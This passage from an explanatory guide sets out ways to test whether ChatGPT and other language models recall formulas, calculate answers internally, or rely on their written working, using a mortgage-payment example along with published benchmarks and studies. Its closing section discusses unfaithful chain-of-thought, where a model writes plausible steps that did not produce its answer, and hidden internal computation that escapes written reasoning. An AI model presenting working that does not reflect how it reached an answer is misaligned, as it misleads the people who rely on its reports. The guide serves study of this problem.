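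Finally, a model can do extra computation internally even when its written reasoning is kept to a minimum. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. In this design the network runs some of its layers more than once before it produces a token, and part of its reasoning never becomes text. It would then have more steps available for the eleven multiplications behind 1.005^360 than its number of layers suggests. A correct payment from Astra with zero reasoning tokens would rule out written working, but it wouldn't rule out a longer internal calculation than an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers could do.

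## Test whether the formula itself was recalled

With tools off and no hidden reasoning, a formula in ChatGPT's reply comes from the network alone. The network may have recalled it whole or put it together for the problem. To find out which, a tester can ask for the formula with no problem attached, remove the familiar names, change the rule behind the formula, or look for the formula in the training text. Testing whether the model calculated the 1,199.10 requires changing the figures instead.

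### Cold recall

Cold recall means reproducing a formula from the names of its variables alone, with no data and no derivation. For the loan, the prompt could be:

> Write the standard formula for the monthly payment on a fixed-rate loan in terms of the amount borrowed P, the monthly interest rate r and the number of payments n. Reply with the formula only.

One try is not enough, because sampling can introduce errors into a formula that the model usually gets right. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used five tries in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from published research in six fields. They gave fourteen models the quantity to predict and the input variables, with symbols, units, descriptions and typical ranges, but no measurements or text from the source papers. Each model had to write the standard formula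 as a short Python function.

GPT-4.1 then compared each answer with the best published formula. It accepted rearrangements and different constants, but not a different exponent, an extra term or another type of function. If at least three of the five answers matched, the formula counted as recalled. A model that writes the right formula 80% of the time would meet this threshold in 94% of cases, compared with 16% for a model that writes it 30% of the time.

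All fourteen models recalled the same 11 of the 118 formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law on the absorption of light and the Gutenberg–Richter law on the frequency of earthquakes. None of them recalled any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1%. GPT-6 recalled 33.9%, slightly less than GPT-5.5 at 34.7%, so a newer model does not necessarily recall more.

These formulas come from active research. As a check, Huang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models the same test on AI-Feynman, a collection of textbook physics equations. The models' average rate was 58.8% there, with GPT-6 reaching 76.0%, compared with an average of 28.3% on SciLaws-Bench. The rate was therefore higher for more familiar formulas, as it should be. GPT-4.1's decisions also agreed with the majority view of five human experts in 89% of a sample of 135 cases.

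ChatGPT will almost certainly pass with a formula as common as the loan formula. To score the replies, the tester can put 213,700, 0.0047 and 341 into each formula. A correct version gives 1,258.81, whatever letters or arrangement it uses.

A pass shows that the model can produce the formula without a problem to solve, but the model may still have derived it in the original reply. A model with hidden reasoning could also pass by deriving the formula before it answers, since deriving the loan formula takes only a geometric series. The tester should therefore count only replies with zero reasoning tokens. A law that summarises measurements, such as the one on earthquakes, can hardly be derived, so a pass is better evidence of recall.

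If a model fails this test but writes the formula in a full reply, it probably needed something in the problem or in its own written working. A failure means less when a field has several accepted formulas, because the model may have recalled a different one. When Huang and colleagues also accepted any other published formula that fit the data well, the overall recall rate rose by only about half a percentage point.

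Familiarity also mattered when the models had data. In another part of the study, they received real measurements and Python, and tried to beat the best published formula. On the 11 problems whose formulas every model recalled, 49% of results were about as accurate as the published formula and 12% were better. On the 46 that no model recalled, the figures were 16% and 36%. The models may have stopped at the formulas they recalled, but famous formulas may also be harder to improve.

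### Neutral variable names

Words such as "loan" and "monthly payment" can bring up the formula before the model has considered the problem. The tester can remove them and keep the mathematics:

> A quantity starts at A. At each step it grows by a factor of 1 + b, then falls by c. Find the c that brings it to zero after k steps.

The answer is the loan formula with different letters, c = A·b(1+b)^k / ((1+b)^k − 1). The prompt now has to state the rule, because nobody could guess the formula from the letters alone.

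Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, removed names for the same reason. Their system looks for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. They left every description of the physical system out of the prompts and labelled the variables x0, x1 and so on, so that the language model would work from data instead of memorised equations. The model proposed sets of operators, such as sine or multiplication, instead of writing the equations itself. A program called PySR then searched for equations that used those operators and fit the data.

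On two collections totaling 122 systems, the best versions of LLM-ACES recovered the right form of about 70% of the equations. The model and the program achieved this together. To measure how much names contribute, a tester has to run the same problem with and without them, several times each.

If ChatGPT solves the loan problem with names but fails without them, the names probably triggered recall. It may also have misread the abstract version, which the tester can check by asking for the quantity after two steps. If the model correctly answers (1+b)²A − (1+b)c − c, it has understood the rule, so recall better explains its success with the named version.

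If ChatGPT solves both versions, it doesn't depend on lending terms. But it may still have recognised the problem, since a quantity that grows by a fixed factor and then loses a fixed amount is a standard exercise. A reply that mentions loans or switches to the letters P, r and n suggests that ChatGPT recognised it.

### A changed law

A more demanding test makes the familiar formula wrong or insufficient, so that recalling it no longer gives the answer.

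The mildest change is to ask for a different variable. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) does this in some of its 239 problems, which cover physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure as taking a known equation, choosing one of its inputs, and solving for that input with algebra software. Other problems in *LLM-SRBench* combine known scientific terms with invented ones.

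Solving the loan formula for the number of payments gives n = −ln(1 − P·r/M) / ln(1+r). This version is also in textbooks, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model derived it. Asking for the interest rate is a better test, because no general formula gives r from P, M and n, and lenders find it by numerical search. If the model gives a neat exact formula for r, the formula is wrong, however familiar it looks.

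A bigger change is to alter the law itself. *NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 tasks of this kind in 12 areas of physics. Huang and colleagues give the example of Newton's law of gravity, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between two masses, changed to F = G′·m₁m₂/r^1.5. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) notes that such changes keep the units consistent, which is why the constant changes too. The model has to choose experiments and work out the law from the results. Doubling the distance would cut the force to 25% of its original value under the real law and to about 35% under the changed one, so a single comparison can show that the remembered formula is wrong.

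Each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three difficulty levels, three versions of the law and three settings, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). The law either stands alone or is part of a simple or complex system with other known equations. According to the Papernotes summary of the benchmark, GPT-5 scored best, with 75.9% of laws correct, but only 40.3% in complex systems. Some failures therefore come from the difficulty of isolating the law in a larger system rather than from repeating the textbook version.

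*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects that tests like these usually keep the known variables and shift the parameters of a known law, so a model can start from the formula it remembers and adjust it. The paper's simulated worlds depart further from real physics, with hidden types of particle or extra dimensions.

Huang and colleagues also tested changed laws in SciLaws-Parallel, a part of their benchmark. For each of the 118 problems, AI agents proposed variants of a published formula, for example by adding a term to a law for earthquake shaking. A simulator produced noisy results from the chosen variant. The models started with no data, decided which experiments to run, and analysed the results in Python, so their scores reflect the experiments they chose and the code they ran as well as the network itself.

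Recall helped the models recover the published form of the law. They recovered at least that form in 92% of cases when every model could recall it, and in 61% when none could. But they found the complete changed law in only 12% to 13% of cases, whether or not they could recall the original. On the Beer–Lambert law, which makes absorption proportional to concentration and to the length of the light's path, all fourteen models recovered the published form, but none found the complete changed law.

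This doesn't prove that the models were stuck on the version they remembered. Noise may have hidden the change, or their experiments may not have exposed it.

GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering 42% of the changed laws. It also recovered about 18 (39%) of those based on the 46 formulas that no model could recall. Recall of the original formula cannot explain those successes. However, the selection process favoured simple, physically plausible variants, so some may resemble other published formulas.

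Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*. In seven difficult tasks, systems in which a language model wrote the equations were almost perfect on standard scientific forms but failed badly on unusual ones, including equations for bacterial growth and the stretching of materials. The models tended to fit the data to familiar templates. Results were better when the model only narrowed the search and a numerical program chose the equation.

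### The loan with a delayed first payment

To apply this test to the loan, suppose that the first payment falls three months after the bank pays out the money, interest accrues in the meantime, and the borrower still makes 360 equal monthly payments. The standard formula assumes a wait of one month. The debt therefore grows for two extra months before the usual schedule begins, and P(1+r)² takes the place of P:

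M = P·r(1+r)^(n+2) / ((1+r)^n − 1)

The 200,000 grows to 202,005, and the payment rises to 1,211.12. Wrong answers are also informative, because different mistakes lead to different payments.

| Payment in the reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 1,199.10 | The standard formula, with the delay ignored |
| 1,211.09 | Simple instead of compound interest for the two extra months |
| 1,211.12 | Correct |
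| 1,213.54 | The loan still ends after 360 months, so there are only 358 payments |
| 1,217.18 | Three extra months of growth instead of two |

An answer of 1,199.10 fits recall of the standard formula, but the model may have overlooked the delay. To check, the tester can ask in a new chat how much the borrower owes just before the first payment, which is about 203,015. If the model gets this right but keeps giving the standard formula for the payment, recall is the better explanation.

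An answer of 1,217.18 suggests that the model made the right kind of change to the formula but miscounted the months. A test that marked answers only as right or wrong would score this reply the same as one that ignored the delay. The tester should also ask for the formula in letters, so that an arithmetic error doesn't hide a correct formula.

The model may also have recalled the correct answer. Finance textbooks cover this case as a "deferred annuity", and a model could know that formula as well as the standard one. Recall is less likely if the loan follows a less common rule, such as charging interest each month on the average of the balances just before and just after the payment. A debt of D then becomes D(1+r) − M(1+r/2), so the payment is the standard one divided by 1+r/2, or 1,196.11 for the original loan.

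The stranger a rule is, the less likely the model is to have memorised the whole formula for it, but the more likely it is to make a mistake. Testing several unusual rules, each in several new chats, is therefore more informative than testing one very strange rule. A model that adapts the formula correctly to most of them is unlikely to have memorised every variant, though it may still have recalled the standard formula and derived the changes.

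### Searching the training text

Researchers who can search a model's training text can check whether it contained the formula. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text, so an outsider can show only that a formula was in print. The loan formula clearly was. If a web search finds no match for an unusual formula, that is weak evidence that the model didn't recall it, because the formula may be in print in another form, and not all training text is on the open web.

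OLMo 2 is one of the few models with open, searchable training text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, used it to give each token in a model's written working a set of memorization scores. The simplest one is local, and measures how closely the model's preferences follow common phrases in the training text:

local score = ρ(P(xᵢ), f(w xᵢ)), for i = 1 to 20

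The 20 most likely next tokens are x₁ to x₂₀, with probabilities P(xᵢ). The string w is the text just before the token, extended back as far as possible while w followed by the token still appears somewhere in the training text, and f(w xᵢ) is how often xᵢ follows w there. The symbol ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are reversed.

Suppose OLMo has written (1+r)^n in the denominator of the loan formula, and we compare only four possible next tokens. If the model ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 and ranking them by frequency in the training text gives 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. A score this high would mean that the model's ranking closely matches how often each token follows those symbols in the training text. Two other scores measure links with important tokens in the question and in the earlier part of the answer.

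In one of the paper's examples, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The 5 had a local score of 0.81, but its score for links with the question was only 0.03. The common phrase apparently influenced the answer more than the list did.

Across the four tasks, local memorization was the strongest of the three influences for 44% to 67% of wrong tokens. But a high memorization score does not mean that a token is wrong, because correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems. Incorrect steps had higher scores when Li and colleagues used rare numbers, words or formats. Memorized patterns helped or caused errors depending on whether they fit the problem.

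The scores are also correlations. A minus sign after (1+r)^n would get a high score even in a correct derivation, since correct mathematics is common in print.

Even direct proof that a model memorised an answer would not rule out calculation. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers on four-digit additions and gave 5% of the training sums false answers, which the models learned to repeat. Yet just before the final layer, the researchers could read the first digit of the true sum about half the time, and that of the false answer only about a tenth of the time. The models were still working out the true sum before the memorised answer replaced it.

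Testers without access to the training text can give the model the opening of a published exercise, stop before the figures, and ask it to continue word for word. If the exercise was about a loan of 184,350 over 23 years and the model supplies both numbers, it has almost certainly seen the exercise, because it could not have calculated which figures the writer chose. In that case, it may also have learned the printed solution. A match on common figures such as 200,000 at 6% would prove little, because the model could have guessed them.

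If the model can't complete the exercise, that is weak evidence that it didn't recall the formula. It may have learned the formula from thousands of other pages, or learned the solution without being able to recite the question. The result is easier to interpret when the training text is public, because the tester can check whether it includes the exercise.

### Plato's square

An older experiment with ChatGPT shows how hard it is to infer recall from the choice of method. The University of Cambridge describes how two education researchers, Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides, gave GPT-4 a problem from a dialogue that Plato wrote in about 385 BCE. In it, Socrates helps an uneducated boy find a square with twice the area of a given one. The solution is to use the diagonal of the given square as the side of the new one. If the given square has side s, its diagonal is s√2, so the new square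 has area 2s².

The researchers expected ChatGPT to repeat this famous solution, but it used algebra and gave the geometrical answer only after they said they were disappointed not to get an "elegant and exact" one. When they asked about Plato's text directly, its answers showed good knowledge of it. Stylianides argued that a model working only from memory would almost certainly have given the classical solution immediately.

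That argument is weak, because multiplying the side by √2 is also a standard answer. ChatGPT could have recalled the algebra as easily as the geometry. The result shows only that it didn't begin with the solution the researchers had in mind.

The next question gives better evidence. The researchers asked ChatGPT to double the area of a rectangle while keeping its proportions. ChatGPT correctly said that the rectangle's diagonal doesn't work, but wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. If the sides are a and b, the diagonals of squares drawn on them have lengths a√2 and b√2, which are the sides of the required rectangle.

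Marco thought there was a "vanishingly small" chance that this false claim came from ChatGPT's stored knowledge. He and Stylianides thought ChatGPT was improvising from their earlier discussion of the square. If they were right, which is plausible, the earlier questions affected the result. The two researchers cautioned against reading too much into their results because they could not see what happened inside the model. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its preference for algebra doesn't show what ChatGPT does today.

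### A formula that nobody had written

ChatGPT cannot recall a whole formula that was not in its training text. A particle physics result from February 2026 is a good example. It concerns the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way.

Each gluon has positive or negative helicity, which describes its spin relative to its motion. According to a standard argument, when exactly one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the simplest level of calculation. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way they call half-collinear. This alignment needs complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions,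 so it doesn't occur in ordinary collisions.

The physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand. The expressions grew quickly, from 2 terms for four gluons to 8 for five and 32 for six. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these expressions for the case in which one gluon comes in and the rest go out. It then saw a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, n:

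A = (1/2^(n−2)) · ∏ (s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2…m}), for m = 2 to n − 1

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the gluons in its label, and ∏ means the brackets are multiplied together. For three gluons there is one bracket, and the amplitude is ½(s_{2,3} + s_{1,2}). For six gluons, the formula has four brackets instead of 32 terms. Half of each bracket is −1, 0 or 1, so their product, the amplitude, is also −1, 0 or 1.

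OpenAI says an internal version of GPT-5.2 then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it. The paper describes the same division of work but calls the second system a new internal model. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, says the team had failed to simplify the expressions and that ChatGPT "just fumbled" when they tried it the previous spring. After the proof, the group spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

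These accounts come from participants, and two of the paper's five authors work for OpenAI. But Anthropic, a competitor, describes the division of work in the same way. Its *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) credits GPT-5.2 with the simplification and the general formula, and people with choosing the problem and the special alignment. It also traces an important part of the idea to earlier work by Edward Witten and others.

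The paper includes a proof of the formula, so its correctness doesn't depend on who found it. The proof starts from a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones, shows that all but one of the terms vanish in this case, and rewrites the remaining term as the product above. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), a later paper, explains why these amplitudes generally vanish for more than three gluons and cites the nonzero results as the half-collinear exception.

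It can be hard to tell whether a formula is new. Alex Lupsasca, another of the physicists, told the Harvard Gazette about an equation for the magnetic fields around pulsars that he couldn't solve. An earlier ChatGPT model solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s. An expert who didn't know the journal could easily have thought the model had discovered the identity itself.

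There is stronger evidence that the gluon formula was new. Specialists had looked for a simple form without success, and textbooks gave the amplitude as zero, so recalling the textbook result would have led to the wrong answer. This practically rules out recall of the whole formula. GPT-5.2 Pro also cannot have copied it from the physicists' expressions, which were much longer and went only up to six gluons.

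A model can still build a new formula from parts it recalls. In 1986, Parke and Taylor published a famous one-term formula for gluon amplitudes with two negative helicities, and a model trained on physics papers would have many examples of long expressions that reduce to simple products. A heuristic such as "try to write this as a product" could have led GPT-5.2 Pro to the pattern. A pattern in the first few cases can fail in later ones, so the proposal alone would have been only a good guess.

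In its follow-up, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity. The model found them using the directed matrix-tree theorem, an established result about networks of points connected by arrows. Here too, the final formulas were new, but the model could have recalled the theorem.

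Novelty also doesn't show where the work took place. GPT-5.2 Pro could have found the pattern inside the network, in pages of hidden working, or with the help of code, and the published accounts don't settle which. The proof took 12 hours of reasoning, which suggests long written working rather than a single forward pass.

The gluon paper has been public since February 2026, so models trained on later text may have seen its formula. If ChatGPT now writes the formula correctly, it may be recalling what GPT-5.2 Pro had to work out.

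## Test whether a number was calculated

The payment on the original loan, 1,199.10, appears in print, so a correct answer doesn't show that ChatGPT calculated it. Changing the figures slightly makes the test more informative. For 200,000 at 0.487% a month over 357 months, the payment is 1,182.77, and a model is very unlikely to have memorized that number for those terms.

The tester should send this question with the GPT-5.5 API request shown earlier, without tools or reasoning, and discard any reply that contains working.

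### Move off the textbook loan

The tester should check the answer to the cent, because an estimate can come very close. A mortgage table might list payments of 1,167.15 at 5.75% a year and 1,199.10 at 6%, both over 360 months. For the new loan, at 5.844% over the same term, a straight line between the two entries gives 1,179.16, and the exact payment is 1,179.12. A model could therefore get within a few cents by adjusting familiar payments, without raising anything to a power.

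To get the cents right, a model that follows the formula must calculate 1.00487^357, which is about 5.66536, to within about 0.0001. Rounding it to 5.67 makes the payment 1,182.57, which is 20 cents too low.

Some wrong answers suggest a cause. A reply of 1,199.10 is probably the stored payment for the textbook loan. A reply of 1,179.12 is the correct payment for 360 months, so the model used the new rate with the familiar term. Using the familiar rate with the new term, 0.5% a month over 357 months, gives 1,202.71.

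One correct answer could still be luck. If a model can estimate the payment to within a dollar either way, there are about 200 possible amounts to the cent, so it will occasionally give the right one by chance, but almost never for five different loans.

The tester should also repeat each question. In the OpenAI forum thread *Has the mathematics ability of chatgpt recently been upgraded?* (2025), users asked ChatGPT for the value of exp(∫₀¹ log(½ + ½cos 2πx) dx), which is exactly 1/4. The replies included 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so a single reply could have suggested either that ChatGPT could solve the problem or that it couldn't. Repetition shows only how consistent the model is, so the tester needs new questions to check whether its method works for other numbers.

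### Lengthen the numbers

The loan question combines a conversion, a power and a division, so a wrong payment doesn't show which step failed. Multiplication on its own is easier to interpret, and the tester can make it harder one digit at a time. The tester can use 100 random pairs of two-digit numbers, 100 pairs of three-digit numbers, and so on, then plot the share of correct answers against the number of digits. With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring lengths could easily be due to chance.

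Length isn't the only source of difficulty. The product 4,000 × 3,000 has eight digits in its two factors but needs only 4 × 3 and some zeros. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, account for this with a score called arithmetic load:

load = total number of digits × number of non-zero digits

The load of a multiplication is the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of those digits that aren't zero. It is 8 × 2 = 16 for 4,000 × 3,000 and 8 × 8 = 64 for 4,127 × 3,658. Across models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Qwen family, accuracy fell as load rose and was often close to zero above 100, which is the load for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The tester should avoid pairs with a shortcut, such as 49 × 51, which equals 50² − 1.

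If the model relies on recall, its accuracy should depend more on how familiar a product is than on how many digits it has. The product 365 × 24 = 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and appears on many web pages. The product 367 × 26 = 9,542 has the same number of digits but is much rarer. A model that only recalls products would get the first right and usually fail on the second.

If the model uses heuristics, its accuracy should decline as the numbers get longer, because rules about an answer's size and last digit leave more digits undetermined in a longer answer. If it uses an algorithm, accuracy should stay high until the numbers are too long for the network's layers to handle, then drop.

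A model that uses a correct algorithm may not show such a clear drop, because occasional errors make its accuracy fall gradually, much like the decline expected from heuristics. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of completing N steps correctly is (1−p)^N. With a failure rate of 1%, the model gets 82% of 20-step calculations right but only 37% of 100-step calculations.

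### What models can multiply without working

In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reports that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while the reasoning model o1 struggled beyond nine digits. He argues that testing a model on longer numbers shows whether it has learned a rule. A student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily extend the method to ten digits, but a model trained on numbers of up to nine digits typically can't.

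A model that handles lengths it never saw in training has learned something general. Failure is less informative, because the model may know the rule but lack the capacity to apply it, as most people would if they had to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. The gap between the two models also doesn't measure what a network can do internally, since o1 could reason in hidden text before answering.

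Models have since improved greatly when they can write out their working. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), a programmer posting as sanand0 describes giving 67 models seven multiplications, five times each. In the first run, reported in *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, average accuracy was 96% on 12 × 12, 66% on a pair of four-digit numbers and 10% on a pair of seven-digit ones. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

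The hardest question in that test, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, had two flaws. No model solved it in the first run, but JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so the test would have marked a correct reply wrong. The factors also use the digits 1 to 9 in order, so their product is a popular calculator curiosity that a model might have memorized. Computing the answer key with exact integers and using random digits in the factors would avoid these problems.

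Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models without written working. They used 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers and 1,000 problems with five to seven nested operations, in which the result of one operation feeds into another. Each prompt began with ten solved examples. The researchers switched off reasoning and, where the API allowed it, started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to give the number immediately. These are some of the results:

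| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2* | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |

For the models with an asterisk, the researchers could not write the start of the reply, which may have biased the scores. They also couldn't control how each provider ran its model, and they warn against ranking the models by these scores. Even so, the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is very large.

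There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to have gotten 98.5% of a random sample of their products right by recalling them whole. It could have used heuristics or an algorithm.

The two tasks also measure different abilities. Qwen3.5-397B was almost perfect at multiplication but solved fewer than one in five nested problems, so it could do one large step far more reliably than several dependent ones. The loan payment needs even more dependent steps, since calculating 1.00487^357 by repeated squaring takes twelve multiplications of long decimals, while the nested problems have at most seven operations. GPT-5.5's 99.8% therefore doesn't show that it can calculate the payment without writing out the steps, and a tester would have to give it the loan problem itself.

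The nested task follows a design by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Baherwani and colleagues report that Greenblatt found in December 2025 that when recent models answered mathematics questions without written reasoning, they did better if the prompt repeated the question. The repetition added no information, so even a seemingly irrelevant change to the prompt can alter the score. The tester should therefore keep the prompt the same at every length.

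A tester can't repeat this experiment exactly on OpenAI's newest models because they have no setting that turns reasoning off. If these models can do even more calculation internally than GPT-5.5, their written working may leave out more of what produced the answer.

### What the wrong answers add

Accuracy alone can't identify the method a model used. Balter and colleagues say this about their own curves, which show when a model breaks down but not which procedure it follows. A model could score 60% by using heuristics that work on 60% of the questions, or by using an algorithm but making mistakes on 40% of them. The wrong answers help distinguish these cases.

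Another question about the new loan is how much a borrower would pay in total by paying the first month's interest, 974, every month for 357 months. The answer is 974 × 357 = 347,718. Several wrong answers are possible, and each fits a different way of producing the number.

| Answer | What went wrong | Process it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 431,676 | This is the total repaid on the textbook loan, 360 × 1,199.10 | Recall |
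| 347,318 | The size and the last two digits are right, but the hundreds digit is wrong | Heuristics |
| 346,718 | The carry from the hundreds to the thousands is missing | An algorithm with a slip |
| 303,888 | The model added 974 × 5 instead of 974 × 50 | An algorithm with misplaced digits |

The middle digits are the best place to look for heuristics because they depend on the most information. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation of each digit as follows:

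s_k = Σ a_i·b_j, for all i + j = k

c_k = (s_k + r_{k−1}) mod 10

r_k = ⌊(s_k + r_{k−1}) / 10⌋

a_i and b_j are the digits of the two factors, counted from the right starting at 0. s_k is the sum of the digit products that belong in column k, c_k is the answer's digit in that column, and r_k is the carry into the next column. "Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

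The last digit of 974 × 357 depends only on 4 × 7 = 28, so it is 8. The hundreds digit depends on 9 × 7 + 7 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 110, plus a carry of 7 from the tens, which makes 117, so it is 7. ChatGPT can therefore get the 8 from a rule about last digits and the leading 3 from a rough estimate of the product's size, but neither helps much with the 7 in the hundreds place.

Bai and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained small transformers on products of four-digit numbers. With standard training, the models learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost one but never the four in between, so they got fewer than 1% of products completely right. A larger model did no better. A model of the original size reached 100% when its training examples included the intermediate steps at first and then gradually dropped them. The failure therefore came from how the models learned, not from a limit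 on what such a small network can calculate.

Models trained on ordinary text make similar errors. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications in the bare form "x × y =", with no room for working. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time. Random errors would match in parity only about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one.

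This is good evidence against simple carrying mistakes in the tens column. A lost carry leaves the digit off by one, which always changes it from odd to even or the reverse, so a model that merely lost carries would have produced the opposite pattern. Qwen3.5-2B seems to have had information about whether the digit was odd or even without having the digit itself, which fits heuristics much better.

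In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. These errors could come from lost carries, but a slightly wrong estimate of the answer's size would produce them too.

Models with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% of the products right and Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4%, but only 69.5% of the smaller model's wrong tens digits matched the correct digit in being odd or even. The Llama and Gemma models in the test showed no such pattern. They got fewer than 30% of the products right, so many of their answers may have been little better than guesses.

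### Slips in addition

Errors in long sums look more like slips in a procedure. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They looked for two types of mistake. In a "close carry" error, the model carries when a column adds to 9, or fails to carry when it adds to 10. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers before adding, so 555,555 + 123,456 might become 555,555 + 12,345,600.

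These two types accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, they most often shifted them by three digits, the length of a full number token. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. The tokenizer can therefore make accuracy rise and fall as numbers get longer, and a tester who tried only 9, 10 and 11 digits could mistake the drop after 9 for a limit on the model's capacity.

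GPT-5 may have reasoned in hidden text before answering, even though the prompt asked for just the answer. Its mistakes may therefore show how it adds in writing rather than within a forward pass.

Some models seem to estimate carries when they add. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated how much the digits to its right contribute, measured in carries. Contributions of 1.51 and 1.98 both mean a carry of 1, but 1.98 is close to 2. The model's errors were mostly off by one and clustered where the contribution was close to a whole number. Someone adding column by column would find 1.98 no harder than 1.51, because each carry is exact. The pattern makes more sense if the model only approximates the contribution and sometimes rounds it the wrong way.

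The appearance of the digits can also affect accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares problems in which a carry runs through every digit with problems whose digits only suggest such a chain. Three versions of a model scored 96.8% to 100% on the real chains and 65.6% to 73.8% on the lookalikes, whereas a reliable algorithm would handle both equally well. The models wrote out their working, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the network calculates without written steps, but it shows why a tester should include misleading patterns.

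A single wrong answer is weak evidence, because different processes can produce the same number. The 346,718 in the table fits a missing carry, but a model could also have combined a slightly low estimate with the correct last three digits. The tester needs dozens of errors, and should compare their pattern with what random wrong digits would produce. GPT-5.5 got only about 15 of 1,000 four-digit products wrong, which is too few, so when testing a strong model, the tester should add digits until the model fails on a quarter or more of the questions.

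## Test whether the written working produced the answer

A model that gets a payment wrong when it has to answer at once may get it right when it writes out its steps. Its reply then contains working, which a reader will naturally take as a record of how the model reached the number. For the textbook loan, the working might be:

```
First month's interest: 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000
1.005^360 ≈ 6.0226
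M = 1,000 × 6.0226 / 5.0226
M ≈ 1,199.10
```

Every line is correct, but the last one may not depend on the others. The network could have recalled 1,199.10 from its training and written the steps because published solutions usually include them. Researchers call written working faithful when it reflects what produced the answer. Faithful and unfaithful working can look identical, so a tester has to change the working and see whether the answer changes.

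This test requires a model whose written working can be edited. Anyone who runs an open model such as gpt-oss can change what it has written so far and let it continue from the altered version. ChatGPT users can't do this, because OpenAI hides the reasoning and gives them no way to rewrite part of a reply.

### Cut the working short

The tester lets the model solve the problem in full, keeps only the first line of its working, adds "Final answer:" and has the model continue. The tester then repeats this with the first two lines, the first three and so on. If the model already gives the right payment after one line, it didn't need the later lines.

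This test works better with the unusual loan (200,000 at 0.487% a month over 357 months, with a payment of 1,182.77) than with the textbook one, because a model could recall the textbook payment wherever its working is cut off. The meaning of the result depends on how much working the model needs to get the payment right.

| Last line kept | What the model did without writing it down |
|---|---|
| None | The whole calculation |
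| 200,000 × 0.00487 = 974 | The power and the division |
| 1.00487^357 ≈ 5.66536 | The division |
| M = 974 × 5.66536 / 4.66536 | Only the final evaluation |

The tester should run each cut about 20 times. If the model is right in 1 of 20 tries with the cut before the line containing the power, and in 18 of 20 with the cut after it, that line affects the answer.

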